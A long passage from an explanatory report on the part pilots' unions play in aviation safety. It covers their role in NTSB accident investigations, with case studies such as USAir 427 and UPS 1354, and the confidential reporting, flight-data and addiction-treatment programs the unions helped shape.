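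A small independent union has no such staff to share. The Independent Pilots Association at UPS had revenue of $16.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Independent Pilots Association*, compared with ALPA's $382.1 million. Both unions had roughly $5,000 per pilot, but an aeronautical engineer costs as much to employ for a union of 3,000 pilots as for one of 78,000.

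## The union's part in accident investigations

After a crash, a pilots' union may have to get its technical people to the site within hours. Before 1938 the government kept ALPA out of accident investigations. Today the union representing the aircraft's pilots usually works on the investigation alongside the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA, although the NTSB alone decides the cause.

People in aviation call this the party system, and each outside organization is a party. The NTSB relies on it because the agency is small. About 400 employees investigate some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transportation, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that one major airline accident can occupy more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

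### Who can be a party

The rules are in Part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). An NTSB official called the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. To qualify, an organization must have had employees, activities or products involved in the accident, and must be able to supply suitable technical people. Only the FAA has a right to take part, so a pilots' union needs an invitation. The union can lose its place if it withholds information, ignores instructions or disrupts the investigation.

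A party's representative cannot hold a legal position or also represent insurers or people claiming damages. Victims' families therefore cannot join through their attorneys. Where practicable, a party should also avoid sending someone directly involved in the accident, so a surviving copilot would not normally serve as a union investigator.

A union's lawyer can still attend witness interviews, because anyone the NTSB interviews may bring one representative, who may be an attorney. The representative can advise the witness but cannot add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. A union could thus have a pilot in the group questioning a captain and a lawyer advising that captain.

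Each party's representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, in which they promise to withhold nothing relevant and to follow the directions of NTSB staff. They also certify that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit, and they give up any later claim of legal privilege over what they receive. But the facts they learn may still be used in court, so a party can see that evidence early.

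### From the crash site to the probable cause

At a first meeting near the site, the investigator-in-charge assigns the parties' people to specialist groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. One group may examine the engines while another looks at the crew's training and procedures. A party can join a group only if it has expertise the group needs, and the NTSB almost never lets it send an outside consultant. These limits are hard on a small union with few engineers of its own.

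Group members must report new information to the group's leader before telling their own organization's coordinator. The groups meet at the end of most days to compare progress. Lawyers and communications staff may not attend, according to NTSB guidance (2024).

Before leaving the site, each group completes its field notes, a record of the facts it gathered, and every member signs them. A member who still disputes a point after discussion signs anyway and writes the objection in the notes. The group's leader later drafts a factual report and sends it to the members for comment. The leader does not need the members' agreement, but members can raise remaining objections at a formal technical review.

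NTSB staff then analyze the facts and write the final report without the parties. Each party may submit in writing its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, which the NTSB puts in a public file. The board members debate the report at a public meeting, where the parties cannot speak to them. A party that objects to the result can petition the NTSB to reconsider, as Elias (2006) explains in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a report for Congress.

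Fact-finding and analysis are harder to separate than these rules suggest, because decisions about which components to test and what to ask the crew depend on ideas about what went wrong. A union pilot who persuades a group to run another test can affect the final report without seeing a draft.

### What union pilots add and what the union gains

The manufacturer knows the design best, the airline has the training and maintenance records, and the union sends investigators who are mostly working airline pilots, often flying the same type of aircraft. They know how crews use a checklist when short of time, and may recognize a switch by its sound on the cockpit recording. The airline has pilots too, but it tends to send managers, and a crew member may be more willing to tell a union colleague about a common shortcut.

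Jim Hall, who chaired the NTSB from 1994 to 2001, described an example in *Remarks by Jim Hall, Chairman*. At a hearing on the crash of USAir Flight 427, test pilots from Boeing and the FAA testified about flights through another aircraft's wake. The next witness was John Cox, a USAir captain who worked on the investigation for ALPA, and Hall introduced him as the "average pilot". Test pilots have unusual skills and know that something is about to happen, so their reactions are a poor guide to how an ordinary crew would respond to a surprise.

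ALPA trains its investigators in three stages, ending with a four-day exercise at Grand Forks, North Dakota, around the hull of a Boeing 727 that FedEx Express donated to the airport. Trainees measure tire marks, transcribe a cockpit recording and interview a flight crew while instructors play NTSB investigators. The course's director, Steve Demko, a former NTSB investigator, told Freeze that it also teaches trainees how to behave in a group.

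In return, the union learns the facts early. Staff of the House Subcommittee on Aviation noted in 2006 that first-hand access lets parties correct problems without waiting for the final report. The union may share the facts with people in its own organization who need them to deal with a safety problem, but it needs the investigator-in-charge's approval to share them more widely.

The union can also contest a finding of pilot error. Behncke's worry that dead pilots would be blamed still applies, because a manufacturer has a strong financial reason to prefer a finding of pilot error to a finding that its product was defective. The airline is a less reliable ally to pilots than the union, because it may be liable for its own training and maintenance as well as its crew's errors. Surviving pilots also have their certificates to protect, because the FAA takes part in the investigation and can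 still bring enforcement action.

### USAir Flight 427

On September 8, 1994, a USAir Boeing 737 approaching Pittsburgh flew into the wake of another airliner, rolled left and dived into the ground. All 132 people aboard died. The flight data suggested that the rudder had swung fully left. Either the rudder's hydraulic control unit had malfunctioned, or one of the pilots had pushed the left pedal and held it.

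The investigation took more than four years and was one of the two longest the NTSB had conducted, according to PBS. Another 737, United Flight 585, had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and investigators could not determine whether the rudder or the wind had caused the crash. In 1996 the crew of an Eastwind Airlines 737 regained control after an unexpected rudder movement and landed safely.

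Later in 1996, testing revealed a dangerous flaw in a valve inside the control unit. The valve had two sliding parts, one inside the other. If the outer one jammed, the inner one could travel too far and move the rudder in the opposite direction from the pilot's command. Boeing reported the discovery to the NTSB, and the redesign and refitting cost well over $100 million, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999).

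In its submission, ALPA argued that this kind of jam had brought down Flight 427, and that at the speed they were flying, the pilots could not have stopped the roll with the controls on the wings. USAir also blamed the rudder. Boeing argued that nobody had proved the valve jammed on this flight. It thought the crew might have applied full left rudder themselves after the wake startled them.

The NTSB's final report, adopted in March 1999, was much closer to ALPA's position. The board concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because of a jam in the valve. Investigators found no clear physical trace of a jam and relied on computer simulations, the sounds the pilots made on the cockpit recording, and comparisons with the United and Eastwind flights. Two years later, the board revised its finding on the United crash and attributed it to the rudder as well.

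ALPA was probably right about Flight 427, but it would have had a reason to defend the crew even if the evidence had been much weaker. Boeing's conduct is stronger evidence for the NTSB's practice of using the parties' technical knowledge while keeping them out of the analysis. The company disclosed an expensive flaw while investigators were gathering facts, then argued in its submission that the flaw had not caused the crash.

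### USAir Flight 5050

Five years before the Pittsburgh crash, ALPA had obstructed an investigation. On September 20, 1989, the captain of USAir Flight 5050 abandoned a takeoff at LaGuardia too late, and the Boeing 737 ran off the runway into the water. Two of the 63 people aboard died. The rudder trim, which holds the rudder to one side without pressure on the pedals, was set fully left, and neither pilot had corrected it before takeoff.

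Federal investigators could not speak to the two pilots for almost 40 hours. The NTSB's accident report says investigators asked USAir and ALPA for interviews and for drug and alcohol test samples about 10 hours after the crash, and again at about 20 hours. USAir's representatives said they did not know where the pilots were. ALPA's representatives at first said the same, then said they were keeping the location secret so that the media could not find the crew. The board called the delay inexcusable and close to interference with a federal investigation.

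The pilots had just survived a fatal crash, and anything they told the NTSB could also reach the FAA, so it was reasonable to give them a few hours to rest and consult a lawyer. They did not need longer. Alcohol leaves the body well within 40 hours, and memories become less reliable as people talk over what happened. The pilots could also have avoided reporters and still spoken to the NTSB. The union protected two members by sacrificing evidence that could have helped everyone else who flew.

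### UPS Flight 1354

On August 14, 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed while approaching Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. The day before the first anniversary, the Independent Pilots Association issued a press release calling for cargo pilots to have the same rest rules as passenger pilots, as Flying reported in *NTSB Boots UPS, Pilots Union from Crash Investigation Team*. The release connected the crash with fatigue, and UPS replied publicly with its own analysis. Neither the union nor UPS had consulted the NTSB first, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

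The NTSB removed both parties from the investigation on August 25, 2014, in letters that Claims Journal (2014) reported. Both had agreed not to comment on the cause before the board reached its conclusion. Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, said that NTSB investigations "depend heavily upon technical input from the accident parties" (ISHN, *Pilots association is kicked out of NTSB's plane crash investigation*, 2014). If one party gives the public its own version, the others are at a disadvantage and may become less willing to cooperate.

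Removing both sides was fair, though it probably did little harm to either. The board met to decide the cause on September 9, about two weeks later, when most of the parties' work was already over. It blamed the crew for continuing an unstable approach and failing to monitor their altitude. It listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor, but attributed this partly to how she had used her time off. The union had been right to raise fatigue, but it publicly blamed the rules more than the board did.

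The Independent Pilots Association had broken its agreement while campaigning for a rule on rest, and such campaigns are also part of a union's job. The anniversary of a crash is a good time to get attention, and a union that has to stay silent for a year or more may miss its best chance. But the union could have kept campaigning on rest rules without discussing the cause of this crash.

Despite the expulsion, the NTSB invited the Independent Pilots Association to be a party to a later investigation, into the crash of a UPS cargo plane taking off from Louisville on November 4, 2025. The plane's left engine and its mounting broke away, and the crash killed the three crew members and at least 11 people on the ground. The other parties were the FAA, UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace and the airline division of the Teamsters, which represents UPS mechanics. A later NTSB list adds the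 equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

The pilots' union had little to defend when an engine fell off during takeoff, but questions about inspection and maintenance directly affected the mechanics' union. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the parts that attached the engine mounting to the wing, which also raised questions about the design.

It is not unusual for more than one union to be a party to an investigation. ALPA and the air traffic controllers' union were both parties to the investigation of the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, according to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. The final report contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026).

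### The conflict-of-interest problem

In the late 1990s, Hall commissioned the research organization RAND to review the party system. The investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, had added to the pressure on him. Investigators suspected that heat from air-conditioning equipment had made fuel vapor in a tank flammable. Boeing told them it had no studies on the question, but it had one on the military version of the 747. Salon reported that the company blamed a misunderstanding between its divisions.

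*Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the party system worked well under most circumstances but had built-in conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation, or appear to. A crash could cost a company a great deal in damages and hurt its reputation, and the NTSB's findings had become more important in lawsuits. According to Elias, RAND wanted experts from universities and government laboratories to become full participants. The researchers also called the NTSB "insular" for making too little use of such people, according to Flight International.

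Supporters of the party system argue that the conflicts cancel out. Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB, told Salon that for every party pushing an investigation one way, others pushed back. This check works only if the other parties know enough to object, and none could correct Boeing's answer about Flight 800 without knowing that the study existed. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, said he had encountered delays and misleading statements from party members "all the time".

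Hall had already given the NTSB's main defense in a speech to aviation lawyers, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* (1998). He doubted that the agency could finish its investigations in a reasonable time without the parties' skills unless it got far more money. He also rejected a proposal by a commission Mineta chaired that the parties take part in the analysis. When RAND's study came out, Hall accused the White House budget office of ignoring repeated requests for more investigators.

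Part of this problem is money. With a larger budget, the NTSB could hire more engineers, but it would still need the manufacturer's data and people who knew the particular aircraft. RAND's proposal was sensible because independent experts could check what the parties said, but these experts could not replace the parties. By 2006 the NTSB had formal agreements with NASA, yet Elias found that outside experts still mostly played supporting roles.

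Parties excluded from the analysis can still lobby the board. Ellen Engleman Conners, a later NTSB chair, said that American Airlines and Airbus had put intense pressure on board members over American Flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001. She maintained that lobbying had delayed the investigation but had not changed any outcome. But the board split over the order in which to list the causes, and the majority gave more prominence to the rudder system's design, and less to American's pilot training, than the staff had recommended. Lobbying may not explain the change, since the new order matched the board's latest recommendations. Elias was more worried that the public would suspect influence whether or not there had been any.

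A pilots' union has less money at stake than an airline or manufacturer, because it is not normally liable for a crash. Its conflict of interest comes mainly from defending its members. US pilots' unions strongly opposed an NTSB recommendation for cockpit video recorders, and ALPA later opposed the recorders in Canada. They argued partly that the images would add little. But video could show which pilot moved a control, which investigators often have to infer, and that evidence could clear a crew as well as incriminate one.

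ALPA also has close ties to the board. Robert Sumwalt, a retired US Airways captain, was an ALPA safety representative for 17 years before joining the NTSB in 2006, and he became its chair in 2017. His experience was useful, and excluding every former union volunteer would deprive the board of many experienced airline pilots. In September 2024 a later chair, Jennifer Homendy, told an ALPA audience, "I am with you." She was mainly supporting safety measures the NTSB had long recommended, according to the NTSB's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*. Still, the board has to judge ALPA's members after a crash, and a manufacturer accused of a design fault might reasonably dislike hearing the board's chair say this.

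### How other countries involve unions

The NTSB's party system is unusual. Under Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. Other countries with a connection to the aircraft can send an accredited representative, who may bring technical advisers. When the NTSB represents the United States in a foreign investigation, it can choose a union pilot as an adviser, but the pilot works under the NTSB's supervision and the union has no separate place in the investigation.

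Canada's Transportation Safety Board can invite someone with a direct interest to observe an investigation if that person would help it. The board also sends a confidential draft of its report to people with a direct interest and considers their comments. A union that receives the draft can therefore challenge the investigators' reasoning before publication, whereas in the United States a union has to submit its arguments without seeing the staff's analysis. ALPA follows Canadian investigations and trains pilots to assist with them.

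A 2010 European Union law requires national investigators to seek comments on a draft report from the authorities concerned, the manufacturer and the airline, but does not require them to consult a pilots' union. Unless investigators choose to consult it, the union may not learn what they concluded about its members until the report is published, after the manufacturer and the airline have had a chance to respond.

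## Confidential safety reporting and flight data

Accident investigators learn mainly from crashes, but most mistakes that could cause a crash do no harm, and often only the crew knows how close they came. A pilot who descends too early because of an ambiguous instruction, then notices and climbs back, could warn everyone else about that instruction. But the pilot has also broken a rule, and the FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate for that, so without some protection the pilot has good reason to keep quiet.

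The United States now gathers this information through a national reporting system at NASA, joint reporting programs at individual airlines, and routine analysis of flight recordings. Pilots' unions helped set the terms of all three.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for an approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew thought this allowed them to descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that altitude was safe only later in the approach, beyond the mountain that the plane hit. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. United had also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do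 with the information", Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's safety reporting system, said in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview for AOPA, a private pilots' association.

In 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting program, which received no reports in six months. Connell said ALPA told the FAA that a reporting system could not work if the FAA received the reports, and proposed NASA instead. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, supported the idea and insisted on strong immunity for people who reported. Connell joined NASA several years after these events, but the lack of reports to the FAA suggests that ALPA had judged its members correctly.

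The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on April 15, 1976, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with money from the FAA. Ames already had scientists studying human error, and NASA could not fine pilots or take away their certificates. The system's designers wanted reporting to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent of the regulator. Independence makes the other promises easier to believe, because pilots don't have to trust the FAA to ignore what it knows.

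Two ASRS analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clarify something, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous. NASA then sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes other identifying details, and destroys the original. In the public database, the code ZZZ replaces the airport's name. AOPA reported that by 2018 the system had handled more than a million reports without revealing a reporter's identity.

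The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions for this protection. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must have filed within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have known about it. Crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify.

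Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, described a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an article about a proposed reporting exchange for AI security incidents. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, so Accascina mistook an instruction to stay out of busy airspace for clearance to enter it. The plane clipped a corner of it. Nothing came of it, but the same garbled message could have led to a collision on another day.

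ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and by April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026. About 42 percent of reports don't involve breaking a rule, according to AOPA, so immunity is not the only reason people file.

ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem. When a report describes a serious hazard, analysts send an alert to an organization that can act on it, such as the FAA or an airport. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In another case, pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, and the plant's mirrors were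 eventually repositioned.

Most reports receive much less attention. As of 2018, only about 7 percent had reached the public database. Connell said funding had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept growing.

### Reporting programs at the airlines

A report to NASA may never reach the person who writes an airline's procedures. Because NASA removes the names, the airline also cannot retrain a pilot who needs it. In 1994 American Airlines started a program with the FAA and American's pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, to deal with both problems. In January 2000 the government announced a national program modeled on American's. Eighteen airlines had already submitted proposals for their own programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Safety Plan Aims to Identify Problems Before Crashes Occur*.

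These programs are called Aviation Safety Action Programs, or ASAPs. By 2009, 73 airlines were taking part, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement for each group of employees. Any party can withdraw at any time, and several programs for pilots have lapsed during disputes with management.

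The reports go to an event review committee with one member each from the airline's management, the union and the FAA. They decide by consensus, so each member must find the decision acceptable, even if they would have chosen a different one. If they cannot agree on a case involving an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency's current guidance, warns that a program will fail if the three organizations overrule their own representatives.

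The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The committee must reject reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The FAA can use the whole of such a report as evidence, and the airline can use it for discipline. The committee must also reject reports of reckless conduct and intentional violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies. In these cases the FAA may investigate the event, but it must gather its own evidence instead of using the pilot's account.

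### An invented example

Suppose a controller tells an airliner to descend to 12,000 feet. The first officer sets 10,000 on the autopilot by mistake. The captain, who is talking to the cabin crew, confirms the setting without looking properly. The plane is at 11,400 feet when the controller asks about its altitude. The pilots climb back, and no other aircraft is nearby.

Both pilots file ASAP reports that evening. The airline's program manager sends the reports to the committee, removing the names if the program uses that option. The FAA member has to attend the meeting because the crew apparently broke a rule. The FAA would have known about the deviation anyway because the controller also reported it, but the committee can still accept the pilots' reports.

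The committee finds nothing reckless or intentional and accepts both reports. It interviews the pilots and learns that the airline's procedures have crews call the cabin at about the time controllers usually give this instruction. The program's database contains four similar reports from the same route into the airport.

The airline's representative wants both pilots to do a simulator session. The union's representative thinks the timing of the cabin call caused the mistake. They agree to a shorter training session on checking altitude settings, and they recommend that the airline change the timing of the call. The FAA member accepts this. The pilots complete the training, which does not go into their personnel files, and the committee closes the case.

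The airline can change or reject the recommendation to move the call, but the program manager must record the reason. At its annual review, the committee should check whether altitude mistakes on that route have become less common.

If the captain alone had filed a report, the committee could have invited the first officer to file one too. A first officer who still did not file would face referral to the FAA, as would a pilot who accepted the committee's protection and then skipped the training.

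*Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (Ganter, Dean and Cloer, 2000) describes meetings of American's committee that the researchers observed for the FAA. The union representative sometimes thought the others were blaming a pilot unfairly, and the FAA representative sometimes thought a rule was clear when the others found it ambiguous. After settling a case, the members tore its page out of their binders for shredding. The researchers thought the need to agree on every case kept the program working well, because no member could leave a disagreement unresolved. A pilot may also accept retraining more readily when a union colleague has agreed to it.

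### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Pilots cannot report mistakes they did not notice. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) can reveal some of these mistakes by analyzing data from ordinary flights. Sensors measure values such as speed, altitude and bank angle, and an onboard recorder stores the readings, usually at least once a second. Some recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Maintenance staff collect the data every few days, or the aircraft sends it wirelessly.

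Software at the airline compares the readings with limits the airline has chosen and flags any reading beyond a limit, called an exceedance. In one example from the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the software flags every bank steeper than 45 degrees and treats one of 60 degrees as more serious. Reviewers then check whether the event was real, since a faulty sensor or a legitimate maneuver, such as switching to a parallel runway, can cause a false alarm.

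Analysts can also look at every flight instead of only those with exceedances. They might compare how fast aircraft descend below 2,000 feet at different airports. If all types of aircraft descend unusually fast at one airport, the cause is more likely the approach or the controllers' instructions than a few careless pilots.

The software hides the details that would identify the crew, but analysts sometimes need to ask the pilots what happened. Only a gatekeeper, normally an airline captain chosen by the pilots' union, can look up who was flying, and only for a limited time. Nobody can contact the crew unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper usually makes the phone call.

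This job goes to a union pilot because the union cannot fire the crew or take away their certificates. If the chief pilot could look up the names, crews might worry more about staying within the software's limits than about flying safely. A pilot anxious to avoid a record of a hard landing might touch down gently but too far along the runway. The drawback is that managers may know somebody keeps making dangerous approaches but be unable to find out who. They have to trust a union volunteer to deal with a colleague.

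AVweb's *FOQA* reported that pilots' unions, and to some extent the airlines, were afraid to start these programs because of the possible legal consequences. A federal rule now prevents the FAA from using data from an approved program in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts, according to the Department of Transportation. The rule doesn't restrict airlines, so pilots still need an agreement with their employer about discipline. The FAA published its guidance in 2004, after about ten years of talks and rulemaking with airlines and unions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

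In 2026, 57 operators had FOQA programs. In a March letter to the FAA, Jangelis (2026), ALPA's aviation safety chair, called the agency's continued review of existing programs "critical" to their quality. Once the FAA could no longer use the data to punish pilots, the union had good reason to want the agency to check that airlines were following their own plans.

### Pooling the data

In 1974, United knew about the danger at Dulles and TWA did not. An airline that keeps its reports and flight data to itself can leave other airlines unaware of a danger in the same way. To prevent this, the FAA's national Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program lets analysts search data from many airlines together. The airlines' data can stay on private servers, and the analysts don't see crew names. They can combine flight data with pilots' written reports. The data might show that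 many aircraft approach one runway too fast, and pilots might explain in their reports that controllers keep them high until late in the descent.

Airlines with an approved FOQA program must show summaries of their data to the FAA at least quarterly, but sharing data with the national program is voluntary. In 2009 the Office of Inspector General found that only 13 major airlines took part in the national program and that it could not yet identify new trends. The program now has data from operators that account for 99 percent of operations in US airspace, according to the FAA's 2026 *Supporting Statement A* on FOQA.

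The public cannot see most of this information. Anyone can search the NASA database, but the airlines' data is exempt from freedom of information requests. Secrecy encourages airlines to contribute, but it can hide a hazard from people who need to know about it. The Office of Inspector General said useful information about a runway incident at Chicago O'Hare was lost because an ASAP had accepted the report and kept it secret.

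### What the unions wanted and what they resisted

The unions have mainly wanted to control who sees a pilot's name and what that person can do with it. In the 1970s, ALPA wanted to keep the original reports from the FAA. The Allied Pilots Association got a seat on the committee that decided what happened to its members at American Airlines. ALPA says it helped the Canadian airline Air Transat set up a safety management system in 2002 and 2003, and that a key part was the company's agreement with the union that reporting would be voluntary and non-punitive. The union then supported national rules in Canada that included such reporting.

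Unions have been less willing to accept consequences for pilots who report. ALPA told the Office of Inspector General that many pilots regarded any corrective action, including extra simulator training, as punishment. That view goes too far, because a pilot who has forgotten how to perform a procedure needs to relearn it, and passengers would be less safe if reporting the lapse excused the pilot from training.

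The unions had a better argument about discipline. An airline may not use an ASAP report to discipline a pilot, but it can act on information it obtains independently. A pilot who reports a mistake and then loses their job over it may not believe that the airline found out another way. In 2008 the Allied Pilots Association accused American of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses and asked for stronger protection, according to NBC DFW. But a rule against disciplining anyone who had filed a report would let pilots protect themselves by filing whenever they expected trouble.

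The unions resist cockpit video recorders because of similar concerns about identification. A table of airspeeds is still useful after an analyst removes the flight number, but video shows who the pilots are. But a gatekeeper could also control access to video, or the airline could keep it only for accident investigators.

### Evidence that the programs find hazards

Ganter and colleagues reported that American's program handled about 17,000 events between 1994 and 1999, and that participants believed less than 1 percent would otherwise have become known. The Los Angeles Times gave a similar figure, about 18,000, but described it as the number of reports on an estimated 11,000 incidents, since two pilots often report the same one. The 1 percent figure is a guess by people who believed in the program, but few of these incidents would have been recorded any other way. In one, a crew accidentally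 shut down an engine while moving fuel between tanks, then restarted it safely. Their reports led to a recommendation for more training, and the airline did not discipline the pilot.

Eight of the nine scenarios in American's human factors training came from the program, and reports also led to better signs and lighting at some airports. NASA says that ASRS reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars nonessential activities on the flight deck during critical phases of flight. NASA said this while celebrating the anniversary of ASRS, but it conceded that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

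Finding a hazard is easier than getting rid of it. The Office of Inspector General described an airline whose pilots filed 310 reports in one quarter. The FAA's summary listed three safety improvements from those reports. At another airline, missed checklist items were the most serious problem in early 2006 and still appeared in the next two quarterly summaries. The auditors took repeated reports of a problem as a sign of an ineffective program. That is too harsh as a general rule, since pilots may keep reporting a problem because they trust the program. But these airlines and the FAA should at least have checked whether the fixes were working.

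### What the numbers cannot show

People choose whether to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports to ASRS fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing reports by flights would help only a little, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report, and that share can change when a union runs a campaign or an airline fires someone. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample.

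FOQA is much better for calculating rates because it records uneventful flights as well as bad ones. If 30 of 10,000 landings exceed a limit one month and 60 of 10,000 do the next, something has probably changed. But flight data can't show why a tired pilot misunderstood an instruction, and the software can flag only the events that someone has programmed it to detect.

### Lawsuits

Confidentiality has legal limits too. The federal law on voluntary safety reports bars the FAA and other agencies from disclosing them when disclosure would discourage reporting. It does not explicitly allow an airline to refuse a court order for its own copies, which people suing after a crash may want. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009), a nonprofit, called for serious work on protecting the data from release in court.

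NASA has less to hand over in a lawsuit because it destroys the original reports. An airline has to keep its safety information for at least two years to see whether its corrective actions work, which leaves its ASAP vulnerable to lawsuits. But these records may be the best evidence that an airline knew about a hazard and ignored it, so complete secrecy would be unfair to victims.

### Whether immunity protects careless pilots

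The programs deliberately protect some careless pilots, because punishing someone for forgetting a checklist item would encourage others to hide the same mistake. The FAA tries to draw the line at recklessness, which it defines as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". A review committee decides whether a pilot was reckless, and its members may have reasons to be lenient. The union represents the pilot, and the airline may not want anyone to look too closely at its training.

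On January 16, 2006, a mechanic looking for an oil leak died in El Paso, Texas, while two pilots ran the aircraft's engine at the gate. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. An FAA inspector who thought the pilots had been reckless complained to the Office of Inspector General. The FAA's member of the committee, a former pilot for the same airline, gave the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

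The pilots received warning letters. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicize a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal, so the committee may have been right that the pilots were not reckless. But when the airline and the union both have reasons to accept a report, the FAA member is the main safeguard, and an inspector who shares a complaint with the people it concerns cannot do that job.

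The auditors recommended that ASAP exclude accidents, as ASRS does. The FAA refused, partly because it thought pilots might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators. The auditors had the stronger case, because the government offers protection to learn about events it would otherwise miss, and it already investigates fatal accidents. The FAA's 2020 guidance defines recklessness more clearly than the old rules did, but it still does not list accidents among the events a committee must exclude.

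## Peer programs for addiction, mental health and conduct

The joint reporting programs at airlines must reject any report that appears to involve alcohol or drugs, so a pilot with a drinking problem cannot use them. That pilot also has a strong reason to tell nobody, because FAA medical standards disqualify people with alcohol or drug dependence, as well as those with several psychiatric conditions. The application form for a medical certificate asks about mental disorders and recent visits to health professionals, and lying on it is a federal crime. A pilot who feels ill can therefore avoid awkward questions by not seeing a doctor.

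Colleagues are more likely than managers to notice that something is wrong with a pilot. A captain and first officer may share a cockpit and hotels for several days, while the chief pilot hardly sees either of them. But a first officer who smells alcohol on a captain may be unwilling to make a report that could end the captain's career. Unions run peer programs partly to give that first officer another option. Because unions also want to keep their members employed, they can more easily persuade a sick pilot to stop flying for a while.

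### The addiction program

The oldest large program is the Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS), which treats pilots for addiction and returns many of them to work. Richard Masters, a physician who advised ALPA, designed it with two airline captains. According to ALPA, they wanted a program that pilots would trust, that airlines and the FAA would see a need for, that somebody else would pay for, and that would not tarnish pilots' image. In 1974 the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, a federal agency, gave ALPA a grant to test the idea for three years. ALPA now runs HIMS as a permanent program.

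In ALPA's *Overcoming Substance Abuse Disorder to Keep Flying* (2024), Craig Ohmsieder, a Spirit captain who chaired the union's HIMS group, said that alcoholism and drug dependency "aren't moral failings; they're medical conditions." An airline that regards drinking as an illness may grant the pilot medical leave instead of firing them for misconduct. Airlines also have a financial reason to prefer treatment, because trained pilots are expensive to replace.

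A case may begin when a pilot asks for help, when a colleague or relative contacts a union volunteer, or when a pilot fails an alcohol test. Shackelford's *Airmen Medical Certification And Substance Dependence*, a law firm's guide, describes the next steps. After an assessment, the pilot completes a 28-day treatment program, preferably as an inpatient, and then three months of intensive outpatient care. The pilot must also attend peer group meetings, find one sponsor among other pilots and another in the company, and undergo psychiatric and neuropsychological evaluations.

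A specially trained medical examiner then sponsors the pilot's application to the FAA. The FAA may grant a special issuance, a conditional medical certificate for someone who does not meet the normal standard. The pilot must abstain from alcohol and drugs and take unannounced tests, and the chief pilot reports on the pilot's conduct. Monitoring can last for the rest of the pilot's career.

### How well HIMS works

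*FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in 2024 the FAA said thousands of pilots had returned to flying through HIMS and put the program's success rate at 85 percent. Congress had already asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study HIMS and a similar program for flight attendants. The study's sponsors in Congress expected the two programs to serve as models for the rest of the transportation industry.

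The National Academies' *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023) could not confirm that HIMS was successful. The researchers asked for the program's detailed records, which ALPA keeps under a contract with the FAA, but both the FAA and ALPA refused. They then suggested that ALPA analyze the records itself, with names removed, and the union refused that too. Finally, the FAA declined their request to compel the release of the data, although the contract says the government owns it.

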